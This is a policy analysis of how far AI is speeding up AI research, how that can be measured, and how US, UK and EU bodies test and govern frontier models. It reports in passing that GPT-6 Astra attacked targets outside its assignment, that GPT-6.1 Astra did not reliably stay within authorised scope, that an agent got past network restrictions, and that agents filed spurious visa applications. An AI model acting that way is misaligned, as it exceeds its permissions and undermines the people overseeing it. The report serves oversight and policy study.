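It is easy to count lines of code, but hard to tell from the count how much productivity has risen. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply if each line were as good as before 2025, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. An earlier guess, published on Redwood Research's blog in October 2025, was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

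How much extra code speeds up AI research depends on how far it can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose research output is C^s × W^(1 − s), where C is the amount of useful code, W is all other work and s is the weight given to coding. If s is one third and W stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. If half of that code is worthless, output is only 1.6 times what it was. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, extra code alone adds nothing.

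The R&D Automation Index instead rates tasks on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human supervision. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of the task from a general request. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Many tasks may also have been close to the border between AL3 and AL4 in February, in which case a modest improvement could have moved them all across it.

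Even a perfect measure of automation would be a poor guide to speed. Imagine a project that takes people 100 days, and an AI system that does its share of the work instantly:

| Share of the work AI does | Days left for people | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Raising the automated share of a project's work from 90% to 99% looks like a small step on a chart, but it would make the project ten times faster if the remaining human work set the pace. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating the last human bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. In practice, the time needed to run experiments would limit the gain.

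OpenAI's "research intern" claim is weaker than it may sound because the definition includes no success rate. OpenAI also reports that someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent workdays shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents' hours can also include a lot of waiting. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include the waiting, each human hour corresponds to only about 1.2 hours of active agent work.

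The fixed engineering task allows the fairest comparison between models, since each starts from the same program and must pass the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program run four times faster. The jump from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up is less useful than it looks, because a 3-fold speed-up already removes 67% of the running time and a 52-fold one removes 98%. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training.

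Setting a direction is harder to test than speeding up a program. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. In a second set, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents given unpublished research questions did all the engineering, but that the original authors rejected both results. In an October test described in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, leading models reliably handled well-defined tasks from Epoch's own work but failed at the more open-ended parts. These studies are small, but they agree with both companies' accounts of what people still do.

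### Has the pace of progress doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the company would reach it by compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The test in OpenAI's policy is whether a model has the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

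In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and a faster worker still has to wait for computers and colleagues. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report concluded that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

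METR published an outside estimate of how much Anthropic's model development had sped up on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, it had access to Anthropic's staff, its data on training and computing power, and the scores of unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR put the pace of improvement at 1.9 times its earlier level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people, and did not think growth in computing power explained the speed-up.

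The best estimate falls short of the threshold of a doubling due to AI, but the evidence can't exclude one. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation at the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. METR also compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is 2018–2024. If progress was slower in those earlier years, as the longer doubling time of the horizon suggests, the present pace would be more than 1.9 times the policy's baseline. However, METR noted that its own figure could be too high, because its index favours tasks that are easy to verify and the period from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

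Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a government reviewer who can keep them confidential. He promised the company's own analysis, including its position against the policy, within weeks.

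The public record looks less dramatic. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. This doesn't contradict METR, which studied one company and included models that outsiders couldn't test. The public index would also be slow to show a change. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the best score would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, and the error range on a single model's score is about three to five points wide. After a year the gap would be 14 points, which would be hard to miss. Anyone who waits for proof that the faster pace is sustained will therefore act many months after it began. In the first six months, a horizon that doubled every two months would grow eightfold.

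*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that people may be unable to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance. An earlier trigger would help, such as a limit on how much work AI may lead before human review must expand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not proposed thresholds at which its automation metrics would trigger limits.

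### Signs that don't depend on the developer's word

A company has reasons to understate or overstate its figures. Chan and colleagues think one might understate automation to avoid government intervention, and a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, might want to appear to be progressing quickly. A government would therefore want evidence it can check itself.

**Computing power.** If a company hands more research to agents, it should use a larger share of its computing power to run its models internally rather than for customers. Outsiders can estimate the total but cannot see this division. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power used for Astra in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Use for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so an observer watching total electricity use would have seen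 almost no change.

Company accounts could help, because governments already collect financial data from companies for tax. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing costs as a share of all research spending, which should rise as AI replaces staff. But the share can also rise without any more automation. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing, the share is 80%. Spending another $4 billion on a larger training run would raise it to 89%.

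Outsiders can use payroll records and professional networking sites to find out how many researchers a company employs and how senior they are. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, as one would expect if agents now do beginners' work. A tighter budget or a preference for experienced people could also explain the drop. Steady or rising headcount doesn't rule out a speedup, because people become more valuable when they do the few tasks that slow everything else down. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers until it no longer needs them.

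**Release intervals.** Anyone can record release dates, but a company can split one large improvement into several small releases. If it goes from gaining six points every three months to gaining three points every six weeks, it releases twice as often but progresses at the same speed. Observers should therefore divide each gain by the time since the last release. They would still miss models that stay inside the company. According to Globaia, METR's estimate was higher than the figure in Anthropic's system card for a released model, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

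**Independent reruns.** A government laboratory could keep a private set of research tasks and test each new public model on them with the same tools, computing budget and time. This would make the results comparable and prevent the company from choosing which ones to publish. Tasks with an open-ended score, such as making a program run faster, would take longer to become too easy than pass-or-fail tasks. Testers should also include work that people have to grade, since AI already does best on tasks that programs can grade. A rising score would show that models were becoming more useful for research, but not that a company was using them that way.

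Another hint is the price of computing power, which Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* should rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows. A rush of new customers or a chip shortage would also raise the price.

The signs are more convincing together when no other single explanation fits them all. A funding shortage would explain why a company has fewer researchers, and a giant training run would explain why it uses more computing, but neither would explain both. If both changes happened while scores on private reruns climbed faster than before, automation would be the more likely cause. Even then, the evidence would come late, because staffing and spending change after a company has reorganised its research.

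Outsiders cannot rerun tasks on a model that a company uses only internally. METR could study such models because Anthropic let it, but Anthropic dropped one check the two had planned, of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR reached a conclusion. The public therefore has only Anthropic's own figure, which Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. By that figure, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety in one week of July.

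## Who carries out these assessments, and how do the results become decisions?

American and British officials need a developer's consent to test its models, as METR does at Anthropic. European officials can demand access, but they have had that power only since August 2026.

### Two American orders

The main American arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for models that are good at hacking:

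1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and decides. A model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
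3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

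A month is long enough for the kind of evaluation METR runs, but too short for an eight-week trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could give serious help with a biological weapon without becoming a covered model.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said in August that the framework had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. Outsiders can't judge how strict the threshold is because the benchmark is secret. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that major developers may not take part and that the sensitive details the government collects about models could attract attackers. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the briefing finds it unclear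 what resources the benchmark will have.

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also called for more intelligence on foreign AI. Its testing rules cover AI that American security agencies use themselves. The NSA and other agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing these systems. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to plan the agencies' computing facilities, including an AI test range if Congress funds it. The agencies have to publish the test methods only "where appropriate" and don't have to publish the plan, so public silence since those dates doesn't show whether they did the work.

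One clause in the memorandum resembles a change gate, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause applies to companies and adversaries, but not to changes a system makes to itself. It also forbids arrangements that would let a company switch off such a system, so a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in its model would have to persuade the agency to stop using it.

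### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body within NIST, tests AI models for the US government. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and in 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often gave the Center models with weakened safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies could join the tests.

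The public reports stopped in June. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the executive order into effect. White House officials also had it take down the May announcement. Some people in the administration resented this because they thought the executive order gave a new group work the Center was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping the Center strong. White House advisers including David Sacks were more worried that overzealous testing by anyone would delay new models.

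The halt outlasted the order's August deadline. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the Center was still publishing no model reports and had no permanent director. The White House had pushed out one director within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften the findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring more money. The Center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

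The Center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still publishes methods. In October it helped to write ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. One of them, which could have helped OpenAI in July, is to confirm that containment works before agents go back to work. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

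The Center has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it, and the best got roughly 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private, but outsiders can still learn a good deal about how the Center would test a model, though not what its own assessments found.

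### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems more capable than people.) The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold reported in mid-October that it had adopted its charter (*White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its findings are due within 120 days, in the first half of February 2027.

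The report must cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study the risks. It also agreed to work out how laboratories should give early warnings. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

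In a television interview two days later, described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton sounded more willing to compel companies. He discussed a case where Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, and said that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. A duty to report incidents would work only if companies also had to search for them regularly, since Anthropic and OpenAI both took weeks or months to notice their own.

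Clayton's two jobs may also conflict. He oversees the agencies that will judge how far foreign AI has advanced, and he now also leads the group that recommends AI policy to the president. American analytic standards require intelligence analysts to work independently of political considerations. If the Force favours light regulation because China is catching up, readers will want to know whether analysts estimated China's progress before the Force chose its policy.

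### Britain and the European Union

The British and European bodies differ most in what they can force a company to do:

| Body | Access to models | Power over a release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA process (US) | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None under the order | Classified benchmark |
| The Center (US) | Voluntary agreements | None | Methods, but no model reports from June to at least November 2026 |
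| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | None | Methods and some results on named models |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn | List of the models with the most serious risks, minus trade secrets |

Britain's AISI is a research body inside a government department and has no power to inspect a company or stop a release. In September 2026 the government's update on its AI plans listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. AISI's influence comes from its technical skill and its publications. It did not publish its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment until 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen the finding earlier, but the model's first customers could not have.

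The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. It can then order the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers are so new that there is little record of how the Commission uses them.

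The Act applies its strictest duties to models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. A company can check this itself before training ends, so the rule is far easier to apply than a secret hacking test. But the rule becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated, a developer two years later could match a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the computation. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to identify them first.

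AISI has tested many leading models but cannot compel companies to take part. The Commission can demand to test any of these models but lacks AISI's experience. The two could share methods, but a company that voluntarily gives AISI access might become more guarded if the results went straight to a regulator that can fine it.

### The argument over secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep tests of AI models' hacking abilities secret. The NSA knows which systems foreign governments are attacking and how, and it can build tests from that knowledge only if the tests stay hidden. A published test also loses its value quickly, because its questions end up in training data. Developers are more willing to share an unreleased model with an agency that can protect it.

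A drawback of this secrecy is that the NSA's decisions about AI leave no public record for courts and outside experts to examine later. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety regulation, where officials work from some combination of published criteria, public comment and such records.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would be especially hard to notice, because the NSA would tell a developer that its model didn't qualify, the developer would have no reason to complain, and no one else would know that the test had taken place.

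Earlier assessments support the critics here, since outside reviewers exposed the errors in the reactor, bioterrorism and Kansas laboratory studies. This is a reason for outside review, but not necessarily for publication, because a government can give outside reviewers security clearances.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as such reviewers. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for a government agency under long-term contracts. They would assess the AI evaluations, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* adds that the long relationship with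 an agency is supposed to help the centres recruit specialists and give objective advice.

These centres would be independent of the companies but not of the Defense Department, which would be paying them to criticise the NSA, one of its own agencies. A centre sponsored by the Energy Department, or a panel that also reported to Congress, would be a better choice. An extra assessor would also use up part of a 30-day window. The Federation admits that its plan would take more time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have staff and secure facilities.

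The assessors could save time by checking the benchmark instead of every model. They might run it on several older models whose hacking ability is well known and see whether it ranks them correctly. They could also give the NSA a model with deliberately weakened tools to see whether the agency's testers notice that the score is too low. Neither check would need to delay a release.

The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order gives none, so a hospital or small bank can't tell why a competitor got early access to a powerful defensive tool and it didn't. This reform is the easiest to adopt because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the test.

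### Evaluators inside the companies

Other proposals would change who examines the companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on tests by developers or by firms they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work within AI companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord has no legal force, and in November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would check whether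 companies were complying.

Embedded evaluators can see what a test before release misses, such as models used only inside the company and monitors that staff have switched off. The pilot review at OpenAI found gaps in the company's monitoring within three weeks. But a company that invites evaluators in can narrow their task or edit their report, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, or end the arrangement. A useful test of the pledges is whether an evaluator may take a serious concern to a government without first asking the company.

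### Four decisions in 2026

Companies made most of the important release decisions in 2026 under their own frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group of safety staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Google DeepMind's framework has "critical capability levels" that work similarly.

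| Decision | Evidence | Threshold | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause (February) | Years of inconclusive capability tests | Anthropic rewrote its own | Anthropic |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 (by early July) | Advanced hacking ability | Unclear, since the order's threshold was not due until August | The US administration |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra (September) | Hacking ability | "Critical" in OpenAI's framework | OpenAI |
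| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Whether the model kept to its authorised tasks | None in OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic explained that some models had come close to its thresholds, but the tests had not clearly shown whether they crossed them. The new policy relies more on published plans and regular risk reports.

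There is a fair argument for the change. A careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and it is better to admit that a test is inconclusive than to pretend otherwise. But the pause now depends on Anthropic's estimate of its own lead, which requires knowing what rivals have not released. Even American intelligence agencies, which had no commercial stake in the answer, both overestimated and underestimated Soviet progress. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to conclude that its lead is too small to require a pause.

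The Claude Fable 5 case is the clearest example of a government stopping a model, and the hardest to evaluate. Anthropic published its safety report on the model on 9 June. A month later, the Congressional Research Service wrote in a briefing that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The briefing does not name the model or give a test result or legal basis for the suspension. The suspension came after Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory clearance, and before the agencies had to set a threshold. Other developers might now be more willing to join "voluntary" reviews to avoid a surprise suspension, though they couldn't learn from this case what level of ability would get their own models suspended.

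OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra followed a published rule more closely. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

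The 2025 framework describes a Critical model as one that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Irregular, the outside firm that tested Astra, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence of its own, or it may have decided to count a borderline model as Critical. Counting borderline models as Critical would be sensible, because a failed attack proves less than a successful one. It also put the burden of uncertain evidence on OpenAI. Anthropic had responded to similar uncertainty in its tests by relaxing its commitment to pause.

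According to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Days earlier the company had paused other training of its most capable models because an agent had got past network restrictions. OpenAI's levels measure capability, so they could not have caught Astra's failure to stay within scope, since a model can become worse at keeping to its instructions without becoming better at hacking.

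"Reliably" should be defined by a number, and the right number depends on how much work the model does. At the rate OpenAI recorded for GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, a million internal coding tasks would produce about 630 flags for serious misbehaviour. A company might tolerate that many from an agent that can only edit a draft, but not from one that can access a bank's payment system.
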